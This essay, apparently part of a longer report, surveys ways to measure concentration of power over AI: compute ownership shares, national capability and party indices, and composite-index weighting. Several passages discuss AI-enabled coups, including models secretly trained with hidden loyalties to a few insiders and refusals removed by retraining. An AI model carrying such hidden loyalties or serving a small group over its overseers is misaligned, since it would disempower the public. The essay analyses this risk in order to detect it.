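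Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* gives Google the largest share, about 25% of all capacity sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's capacity comes from chips it designed itself, so it depends less on Nvidia than the other four companies do. The five companies' shares imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of at least about 1,150 for compute ownership.

Owners and users of AI chips are often different companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented capacity to the cloud company that provides it, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers were using in December 2025. The last column shows each median estimate divided by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's rough figure for the world's operating capacity at the time.

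| Developer | Capacity in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

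OpenAI ranks first among these developers by chips used, though its lead over Google DeepMind is well within the margin of error. It would rank close to last by chips owned. Each ranking reflects part of its position. OpenAI decides what the chips do from day to day, but only while its suppliers provide them, and the suppliers can't freely use capacity they have already promised to OpenAI.

The five developers together used about 38% of the world's capacity. If they were the whole market, the HHI would be about 2,220. When everyone else's capacity is included in the total, their shares add only about 325 points to the index. The first figure is more useful for studying competition at the frontier, and the second for studying control of computing in general.

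The estimates also cast doubt on the figure from Stead and Hobbs that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of AI computing capacity. If the five largest owners have 71%, a share that large for those three would leave less than 5% for Meta and Oracle together, but Meta's main AI lab alone was using about 6%. Meta may rent some of that capacity, and the two estimates may refer to different dates.

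The unit of measurement can also change the shares. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures how much work chips can do when running AI agents. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while capacity in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied 73% of the capacity for running agents but only 50% of the 8-bit capacity, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). If one company owned all the Blackwell chips and another owned everything else, the HHI would be 5,000 based on 8-bit capacity and 6,058 based on capacity for running agents. However, the capacity for running agents is a model's estimate, and in one test a Blackwell system produced about half the output the model predicted.

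Shares of computing capacity also go out of date quickly. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the chips that existed at the end of 2025 would provide only about 30% of total capacity a year later, so new purchases could have changed the ranking of owners by now. The OECD's 2026 brief still relies on 2023 figures for the market shares of the three largest cloud providers (74% combined) and of Nvidia in graphics chips (90%).

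Counting compute by physical location gives another distribution. The OECD working paper *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* counts the cloud regions in each country that have hardware suited to AI. If an American company owns a data centre in France and rents it to a British developer, the capacity is French by location, American by ownership and British by use. France could regulate or seize the building, the American company could end the lease, and the British developer would choose which models to train there.

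## Political concentration

Governments command armies, collect taxes and can seize data centres, so a measure of power over AI has to include political power. Political scientists have several measures of how power is distributed among states and within them. Most track things rulers have historically needed, such as soldiers, voters and skilled workers, some of which AI may make less necessary.

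### Power among states

The most widely used score for a country's power is the Composite Index of National Capability. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set that runs from 1816 to 2022, calculates it from six quantities. Each country's amount of each quantity becomes a share of the world total, and the index is the average of the six shares. Suppose there are only three countries:

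| Share of world total | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total population | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Urban population | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Iron and steel production | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Energy consumption | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Military personnel | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Military spending | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Capability index | 55% | 31.7% | 13.3% |

In 1973 Ray and Singer, in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System*, proposed a way to summarise such shares. With n countries and sᵢ for the share of country i:

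concentration = √((sum of sᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n))

The index is the standard deviation of the shares, divided by the largest standard deviation that n countries could have. It is 0 when all countries are equal and 1 when one country has everything. In the example, the squared shares add up to 0.421, so the index is √((0.421 − 0.333)/0.667), or 0.36.

Ray and Singer needed a measure with a fixed range because they were studying the major powers from 1816 to 1965, whose number varied between five and eight. The lowest possible HHI and the highest possible Gini coefficient both depend on the number of countries, which makes scores from different years hard to compare.

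Ray and Singer's index behaves partly like a measure of inequality and partly like a measure of concentration. Four countries with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% score 0.26. If each country splits in half, the index falls by about a third, to 0.17, while the HHI halves and the Gini coefficient stays at 0.25. *A Generalized Index of Concentration* (Taagepera and Ray, 1977) places the index in a family that also includes one based on entropy.

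Because the index has a fixed range, two equal empires that divide the world between them score 0, the same as five equal powers. If each empire then loses a fifth of its power to five small new states of its own, the index rises from 0 to 0.51, so decolonisation would look like a sharp increase in concentration.

A country's score on the capability index depends on what the index counts. A country that trained the world's best AI model would gain little on this index, except through the electricity its data centres used. Newer indices from Pardee, a forecasting institute at the University of Denver, add technology, nuclear weapons, and diplomatic and alliance networks. Data errors can also distort scores. Correlates of War once recorded 15.2 million Russian military personnel for the year 2000 instead of about 1 million, and correcting that entry cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

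Beckley argues in *The Power of Nations* that gross figures such as population and GDP mislead because they leave out a country's liabilities. Suppose one country has a billion people who each produce $10,000 a year, and another has 300 million who each produce $30,000. The first produces $10 trillion and the second $9 trillion. But if feeding, governing and policing each person costs $6,000, the first country has $4 trillion left for other purposes and the second has $7.2 trillion.

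What counts as a cost is debatable, because spending on schools and hospitals also makes people more productive. The distinction matters more if AI does much of the work, since people would then add less to output but cost as much as before. A large population could then lower a country's score on a net measure while still raising its score on the capability index.

### Parties, resources and constraints

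All these measures treat a country as one actor, so their values are the same whether a parliament or a dictator directs its army. The most common measure of power within a country is the effective number of parties, which Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera introduced in 1979. It applies the effective number based on the HHI to parties. *Effective Number of Parties*, by Casal Bértoa, gives one version for votes and another for seats. Suppose three parties win 40%, 35% and 25% of the votes but 55%, 35% and 10% of the seats. The effective number is 2.9 by votes and 2.3 by seats, so the electoral system has reduced it by about 0.6.

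Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties* notes that very different party systems can have the same effective number of parties. A parliament with three equal parties has an effective number of 3.0, and so does one where a single party has 54% of the seats, enough to pass any ordinary law alone, and five others have 9.2% each.

The measure also doesn't capture how much power parliament has. The German parliament elected in September 1930 had about seven effective parties, but the government relied increasingly on presidential emergency decrees. In 1968, *Measuring the Concentration of Power in Political Systems* objected more broadly that many studies had confirmed that a few people control many others, but hardly any had systematically compared the power relations among those few.

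In *Introduction*, the political scientist Vanhanen looked for the sources of political competition in society. He assumed that a country has competing parties when many groups hold resources that can give them power. His measure in *Index of Power Resources (IPR) 2007* uses literacy, enrolment in higher education, the share of family farms, the size of the agricultural population and an estimate of how decentralised the rest of the economy is. An earlier version explained about 66% of the variation in democracy across most independent states between 1850 and 1993.

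Land reform or mass schooling would raise a country's score. But literacy and degrees give people political leverage partly because employers and governments need their skills. If AI could do the same work cheaply, that leverage would shrink while the literacy rate stayed the same. The historical correlation comes from a period when rulers could not replace those skills with AI, so it may not hold in the future.

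V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, measures constraints on rulers more directly. For each country, it asks several experts questions such as how often the government complies with important court rulings it dislikes. A statistical model adjusts for experts who grade more strictly than others and combines the answers into indices of judicial and legislative constraints. These indices can detect when a ruler ignores the courts without changing any law, which a count of parties would miss.

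Vanhanen thought rival measures of democracy "depend too much on subjective evaluations". Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little global decline in democracy over the previous decade, although expert ratings did show a decline. The experts may have become more pessimistic, or rulers may have turned to subtler methods that the objective indicators miss. Neither kind of evidence would detect a change that nobody outside the ruling group had noticed.

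### The coalition a ruler needs

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, defines the winning coalition as the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. It may include millions of voters in a democracy but only a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship. A ruler can keep a small coalition loyal with private rewards, but a large one requires benefits that everyone shares.

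Nobody can directly count the members of the winning coalition in most countries, so Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues estimated its size from four features of the political system, including whether the regime is civilian and whether people compete for the top job. The estimate would change after a coup or the end of contested elections. But if a general replaced most of the army with obedient machines, the coalition would shrink and the estimate would not, because all four features would stay the same.

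Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider that possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A coup has so far needed soldiers and officials who could refuse to take part, and AI that did their work would remove this check. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could help a small group:

- A head of state or company could deploy AI systems that are loyal to that person instead of to the law or the institution.
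- Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that other people then use in government or the armed forces.
- A few people could have exclusive access to systems much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, cyberattacks or weapons design.

Stead and Hobbs extend the argument about coalitions to companies, whose leaders depend on boards and senior executives. They define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario in which one actor or a small group uses power acquired through AI to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

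The definition separates this danger from ordinary market dominance, but it doesn't set numerical thresholds for "severely" or "meaningfully". It is also better for classifying outcomes than for warning of them, because by the time all three parts are present it is too late to act. The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts has a related problem, because it puts authoritarian lock-in on the same level as a million deaths, though they acknowledge that it might belong closer to 100 million.

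### What an indicator should track

If Davidson and colleagues are right, an early indicator should track how many people must cooperate, who can direct the most capable systems, and how far internal systems are ahead of public ones. Stead and Hobbs's 2026 framework lists mechanisms relevant to all three, such as uneven access to models and military automation, but doesn't include a numerical index of them.

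A measurer could list critical tasks, such as deploying riot police, freezing bank accounts or counting votes. For each task, they could count the fewest people who must cooperate to carry it out and the number of others who could stop them. If five people could deploy a police force's drones and nobody else could ground them, the two numbers would be five and zero, even if the force had 50,000 officers who might otherwise act as a check.

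Replacing people with AI systems also makes it important to know what the systems would refuse to do. *PowerBench*, a test of language models, provides some evidence. But if all the systems are copies of one model, whoever can retrain it may be able to remove the refusals from all of them at once.

**Control of the most capable systems.** The people who control a model are those who can change its training or instructions, or give it orders that nobody else sees. Formal rules may not show who these people are. If a company requires two signatures to change a model but one engineer has a password that bypasses the rule, the smallest group that can change the model is one person.

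The simplest measure of the gap between internal and public systems is the delay between a developer's first use of a model and its release. The same delay gives insiders a bigger advantage when progress is faster. If capabilities double every six months, a six-month delay gives insiders a twofold lead, but if they double every two months, the lead is eightfold. The number of insiders matters too, because a model that 5,000 employees use is harder to turn against the public in secret than one that only ten people can use.

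Outsiders can't observe most of this. Companies publish release dates but seldom say who can retrain a model on their own, and governments have security reasons not to reveal who can give orders to military systems. An inspector with confidential access could collect the numbers and publish only whether they fall below an agreed minimum.

### A secret takeover with steady shares

Suppose four developers supply the AI systems that a country's ministries, police, banks and news sites use. Their shares of use are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Five people inside the two largest developers secretly train both companies' models to obey them in a crisis. Customers notice nothing, and all four shares stay the same.

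| Measure | Result after the secret change | What could eventually move it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index | No change | War, or a change in industry or population |
| Ray and Singer's index for developers | Stays at 0.26 | Customers changing developer |
| Effective number of parties | No change | An election or a ban on parties |
| Index of power resources | No change | Changes in education or ownership |
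| V-Dem's constraints | No change | The group openly defying courts or parliament |
| Estimated coalition size | No change | A coup, or the end of contested elections |

The formulas could register the takeover if the measurer knew to count the five conspirators as one actor. That actor would hold 70%, alongside developers with 20% and 10%. Ray and Singer's index would then be 0.56 instead of 0.26, and the effective number of actors would be 1.9 instead of 3.3. The error is in the list of actors, so a better formula applied to the same list wouldn't help.

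Counting the people who could alter the models would have revealed the risk before the conspiracy began. If any five employees could change both models unnoticed, the country was already vulnerable, whether or not anyone intended to exploit it. Auditors can also search a finished model for hidden loyalties, but if they find none, they may only have missed the inputs that trigger those loyalties.

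### Why averages move too little

A simple calculation shows how the danger could rise suddenly while a broad index changes slowly. Suppose a takeover needs the work of 10,000 people. Each has a 1% chance of refusing, independently of the others, and a single refusal exposes the plot and stops it. With N people, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99 to the power N. As AI takes over their tasks, the figures change as follows:

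| Share of tasks that AI does | People still needed | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | Practically zero |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 100 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 90% |

The first 90 percentage points of automation make almost no difference to the chance of success. The next nine raise it to more than a third, and less than one more point raises it to 90%. An index of average automation would therefore rise most while the plot still had almost no chance of success, and hardly move when success became likely.

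Real refusals aren't independent, because soldiers watch what other soldiers do. A whole unit may obey or mutiny together, so 10,000 people may amount to far fewer separate checks. One refusal may also fail to stop a plot. Both points make the change less abrupt than in the table, and nobody knows where the change is steepest for a real government. An average is also a weaker measure when a takeover needs several things at once. A group that controls payments, communications and the police but not the army may still fail, and gaining the army could matter more than the other three combined.

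### Measuring reversibility

Two governments may use the same AI provider equally but differ greatly in how easily they could stop. Suppose both use it for 90% of their administrative decisions. One has kept trained staff, holds its own copies of the records and can end the contract in a month. The other has dismissed its staff and can read its records only through the provider's software. The provider's share of decisions is the same in both cases, so reversibility has to be measured separately.

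Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegating authority to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, who may still have effective decision rights, alternatives to the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent when people have no realistic way to restore their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish the ability to prevent a catastrophe from the ability to recover from one, though the same institutions may provide both.

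A measure of reversibility could record who would have to act to restore control, how long they would need, and whether they could do it against the power-holder's wishes. A safeguard that depends on the power-holder's cooperation is not a real safeguard. For example, a contract that lets a government leave an AI provider is worth little if leaving requires the provider's help. Time matters because a power-holder may be able to disable a slow safeguard before it takes effect. An election three years away offers no protection against a group that can replace the electoral commission in six months.

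Governments could test some of this in drills, such as running a tax office for a week without its usual AI system. A drill would reveal missing staff or inaccessible records, but it can't reproduce an opponent trying to keep control. Stead and Hobbs also describe forms of entrenchment that would be hard to test, such as values built into AI systems that persist after the leaders who chose them die.

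### The case that institutions and rivals would prevail

Sceptics doubt that a lead in AI would turn into political rule so easily. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the speed at which organisations and institutions adopt AI limits its effects, however quickly the models improve. They also worry that restricting access to AI in the name of safety would concentrate power. On their view, a company with a capable model would still be far from commanding an army, whose weapons, bases and supply lines still depend on people.

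Rivals provide another check. A group that seized power openly would face other companies with similar models and other countries with their own forces. A secret group would have to keep the models' hidden loyalties intact through retraining, security tests and competitors' scrutiny. Beckley's argument about states supports a similar caution, since a country's gross resources have often been a poor guide to what it can achieve.

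Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt any takeover that requires AI throughout the economy. It is a weaker reason to doubt one that requires AI in only a few critical functions, because a government can automate its surveillance or drones long before most businesses automate their offices. Rivals deter a group only if they are close enough behind to respond in time. Stead and Hobbs accept that foreign or commercial rivals have often brought down leaders, but suggest that a self-reinforcing lead in AI could end this pattern.

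The sceptics' confidence in institutions depends on how many people must still cooperate. Courts, parliaments and electoral commissions rely on others to enforce their decisions, so a ruling against the group restrains it only if the group does not control the officials, officers or machines that carry out the ruling.

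## Combining several kinds of power in one index

One company may have the most chips and another the most users, while a government has the legal authority to shut both down. Ranking them by overall power requires a composite index, a single score built from several indicators. The United Nations' Human Development Index, for example, combines life expectancy, schooling and income. In 2025 Kim and colleagues proposed the AI Power Disparity Index, a composite index of power over AI, but did not calculate it.

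### The AI Power Disparity Index

Kim and colleagues give two reasons for wanting an index. They think someone should track who holds power over AI, as V-Dem tracks how democratic countries are, because democracies depend on institutions that spread power. They also point out that policymakers have acted on simple figures such as the HHI and the Human Development Index.

The index covers only "power over" in its "episodic" form, meaning power that an actor exercises. A cloud company that could cut off its customers but never does would then seem to score nothing for that ability. But one of the index's four dimensions is how far an actor *can* change another's behaviour, so the design isn't entirely consistent. Whoever builds the index will have to choose whether to count power that is never exercised.

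The four dimensions come from Dahl. The table applies them to two of the four groups of actors, using Kim and colleagues' own examples.

| Dimension | Meaning | Technology sector over civil society | Civil society over technology sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bases | Resources an actor can draw on | Highly capable models | Data, public pressure, policy expertise, sometimes money |
| Means | Ways of using them | People's use of the models | Audits, lawsuits, advocacy |
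| Scope | Behaviour the actor can affect | From relying on AI search results to self-harm | Following standards |
| Degree | Change in the probability of that behaviour | Varies widely | High if the effort succeeds |

They add what the actor gives up to exert influence and what the other side gives up by complying, which makes six entries for each relationship. With four groups, each able to influence the other three, there are 12 relationships, so the index needs at least 72 entries. If the index listed ten technology companies separately instead of treating the technology sector as one group, there would be 13 actors, 156 relationships and 936 entries.

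Most of the examples are still descriptions, and quantifying them will require proxies. Kim and colleagues mention counting press releases to measure an actor's means of influencing the political agenda, but concede that this would capture the influence only partly. They also conclude that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, but infer this from cheaper hardware, rising investment and better models. These are all changes in bases, so the conclusion also needs evidence about the other dimensions.

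No one appears to have published a computed version of the index since. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents a related instrument, the AI Pluralism Index, which evaluates AI producers by how much the people a system affects can shape its objectives, data, safeguards and deployment. It is closer to a measure of how much producers share their power than of how much power they have.

Kim and colleagues call it "futile" to look for a single number for an actor's total power over everyone else. They would publish a profile of each actor, a set of numbers for each relationship and a written report. But they say one could in theory add up an actor's relationships, and they hope regulators will use the index much as they use the HHI, a single figure.

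### Putting indicators on one scale and weighting them

For constructing the index, Kim and colleagues refer to a 2008 handbook by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Their paper covers the first of the handbook's ten steps, the theoretical framework, but later steps affect the final ranking most.

Chips, lawsuits and lobbying budgets have different units, so the measurer first normalises them (converts them to a common scale). Suppose three companies have 100,000, 200,000 and 1,000,000 chips.

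| Method | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank, counting up from the smallest | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Min-max: (value − minimum)/(maximum − minimum) | 0 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Fraction of the leader's total | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Standard deviations from the average | −0.83 | −0.58 | 1.41 |

Only the third method preserves the ratios between the companies. Min-max scoring gives the smallest company a score of zero, so the company with 100,000 chips appears to have none. The scores also depend on the largest and smallest values. If the largest company doubled its chips, the middle company's score would fall from 0.11 to 0.05 even though it still had 200,000 chips.

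The next step is to choose the weights. Most composite indices weight all indicators equally, but the European Commission handbook treats this as a value judgement, like any other choice of weights. Equal weights can also unintentionally favour whichever category has more indicators. If an index had six indicators of bases and two of means, bases would get 75% of the total weight. An index of power over AI is at real risk of this, because resources are much easier to count than ways of using them.

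Overlapping indicators cause a similar problem. Chips, electricity use and spending on data centres tend to rise together, so an index with all three would count computing power almost three times. But dropping every correlated indicator isn't always right. In one data set in the handbook, the share of firms using the internet had a correlation of 0.88 with the share that had a website, but the two may measure different aspects of how firms adopt technology.

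The European Commission handbook compares five weighting methods on an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Patents received 17% of the weight under one method and 9% under another. Finland came first under all five, though it tied with two other countries under one. South Korea's position ranged from second to sixth and the Netherlands' from sixth to eleventh. An index of AI power might likewise identify a clear leader reliably but rank the others much less reliably.

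### Whether one kind of power can replace another

Suppose one actor scores 0.9 for computing power and 0.1 for legal authority, and another scores 0.45 for both. Even with equal weights, which actor ranks as more powerful depends on how the measurer combines the scores.

| Rule | Actor with 0.9 and 0.1 | Actor with 0.45 and 0.45 | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.90 | 0.45 | First |
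| Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | 0.45 | First |
| Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.45 | Second |
| Lowest score | 0.10 | 0.45 | Second |

The arithmetic mean treats the two kinds of power as perfect substitutes, so a gain of 0.1 in one always offsets a loss of 0.1 in the other. Under the geometric mean, here the square root of the product, the gain and loss must be proportional. If the first actor lost half its legal authority, it would have to double its computing power to compensate, which would put it above the scale's maximum. An actor with zero on either dimension has a geometric mean of zero. Because min-max scoring assigns zero to the lowest value, the actor with the fewest chips would get an index score of zero regardless of its legal authority.

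The arithmetic mean (ε = 0) and the geometric mean (ε = 1) are both special cases of the formula for Atkinson's equal equivalent, applied to one actor's scores instead of to many actors' holdings. The ranking of the two actors reverses at an ε of about 0.26, which is only a modest departure from perfect substitution.

The Human Development Index switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean in 2010 to stop treating its three dimensions as perfect substitutes, as VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains. Critics complained that the change made Africa look much worse than it should. In NYU DRI's *What the New HDI Tells Us About Africa*, a defender who had taken part in the decision replied that people should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like its results. The principle behind the geometric mean was that people benefit more from improving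 something they have little of.

That principle concerns welfare and doesn't automatically apply to power. A geometric mean of power makes sense only if different kinds of power depend on one another. This is plausible for bases and means, since an actor with vast resources and no way to use them has little influence. Money and computing power are closer to substitutes, because a rich company can rent chips. And if a government can seize every data centre in the country, its lack of chips may hardly matter, which favours taking the highest score. An index could use a different rule for each pair, but someone would have to justify each choice.

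Another approach is to count the indicators on which one actor leads another, which avoids having to decide how much of one kind of power makes up for another. But it can fail to produce a ranking. In an example in the European Commission handbook, based on one by Condorcet, A leads B on 33 of 60 indicators, B leads C on 42, and C leads A on 35.

Awarding points for each rank avoids such cycles, but removing one country can reverse the order of the others. In a second example, seven indicators rank four countries, and the totals are 13 points for A, 12 for B, 11 for C and 6 for D. If D drops out and the others are re-scored, C has 8 points, B has 7 and A has 6. Likewise, if the weakest AI developer went bankrupt, the order of its rivals could reverse even though none of them had changed.

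Sensitivity analysis tests how much such choices matter. In the example with two actors, the first leads on the arithmetic mean if computing power has more than 44% of the weight, and on the geometric mean if it has more than 68%. Reporting these thresholds would show readers that the type of mean affects the ranking only for weights between them.

### One number or a dashboard

A single number is easy to follow over time and attracts more attention than a long list of indicators. It can also change behaviour. Kim and colleagues say the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on how much they disclose, encouraged them to become more transparent on average.

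The political scientist David Baldwin has long objected to general scores of power. His 1979 article *Power Analysis and World Politics* argued that nobody can assess an actor's power without specifying whom it is trying to influence and to do what. An actor with great resources may fail because they don't suit the contest, rather than because it used them badly, just as a player with a great bridge hand may lose at poker. Some resources can even become liabilities. For example, a candidate for mayor who threatened voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose. An index therefore can't use a fixed positive weight to represent a resource that helps in one contest and harms in another.

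Baldwin notes in *Power and International Relations* that political power has no equivalent of money in which its dimensions could be added up. Computing capacity may be a partial exception, because its owner can sell it or use it for many kinds of work. The authority to license a data centre is much harder to convert into anything else.

Kitchen (2026), in *Methods of National Power Analysis*, makes a similar case against adding up the power of countries, and gives an example of how a proxy can mislead. In 2014 Nigeria revised how it calculates GDP, which raised the figure by 89%. Any formula based on GDP would have shown a large gain in power when only the statistics had changed.

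Scoring also gives people a reason to improve their score instead of what it is meant to measure. Kitchen cites the Vietnam War, when the US defence department judged its performance by counts of enemy dead. An AI company that wanted to look less powerful could publish fewer press releases and lobby in private. Its score would fall while its influence stayed the same or grew. This risk is smaller for an index of transparency, because a company usually has to disclose something to score better.

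The alternative is a dashboard, which shows several indicators without combining them, as Aoki proposes for digital markets. A dashboard shows differences that are lost in a total. For example, in the European Commission handbook's index of technological achievement, Finland scores 74 and Japan 70, but on patents alone Finland scores 19 and Japan 100.

A dashboard seldom shows which of two actors is more powerful, though, because it ranks one above the other only if the first leads on every indicator. If leads on different indicators were independent, a dashboard with two indicators would rank half of all pairs of actors, and one with six would rank only 3%. In practice, rich companies lead on many indicators, so the share would be higher. For the remaining pairs, readers have to weigh the indicators themselves, and nobody records the weights they use.

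Kitchen warns that dashboards can also create false confidence, especially if they rely on weighted proxies, and recommends assessing each domain separately. Combining measures within one domain is sometimes reasonable, and has worked best for economic, financial and technological questions, where the parts have monetary values. Baldwin also allows analysts to define the context broadly, so the objection doesn't rule out every composite. For example, an index could measure companies' ability to deny foreign customers access to advanced AI, and its weights could be judged against that purpose. A dashboard is better for measuring "power over AI" in general, because there is no definite purpose against which to judge the weights. It might include a tool that lets readers apply their own weights and see what changes.

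### Whose judgement sets the weights

Kim and colleagues recommend designing the index with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds. In the first round, participants from industry, academia, government and civil society would discuss what the index should capture. Later questions would cover the groups of actors, the dimensions, the indicators and the data sources. After each round, the organisers would summarise the ideas and how much support each had, stopping when the answers became stable. Anonymity is meant to keep people from deferring to participants with more status.

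The weights, however, are not on the list of topics for these rounds. The organising team would set them in later steps, seeking more expert advice "as appropriate". Unless the team decides otherwise, its own judgement would determine how much legal authority counts relative to computing power.

If the team consulted experts about weights, it could ask each expert to divide 100 points among the indicators, and then average their answers. According to the European Commission handbook, this works for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because people become inconsistent with longer lists. Experts may also give more points to what they consider urgent than to what they consider important.

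The result would depend on who was on the panel. Suppose industry experts give computing power 30 points out of 100 and everyone else gives it 60. With equal numbers of each, the average is 45, and the actor with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 leads on the arithmetic mean. If industry experts hold two-thirds of the seats, the average is 40 and the other actor leads. Anonymity wouldn't prevent this, and companies have an interest in weights that make them look weak. Kim and colleagues propose recruiting the first participants through the organisers' contacts, then correcting any imbalance with a second round of recruitment that includes open public calls.

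The European Commission handbook treats ordinary voters as the proper experts on the most general weights, such as those between economic and environmental goals, because the question is political. How much weight to give market power relative to the power to regulate is also a political question. Few members of the public would find it easy to divide 100 points among such abstractions, so pollsters might instead ask how worried they are about each kind of power. The answers would measure concern, not how much power anyone has.
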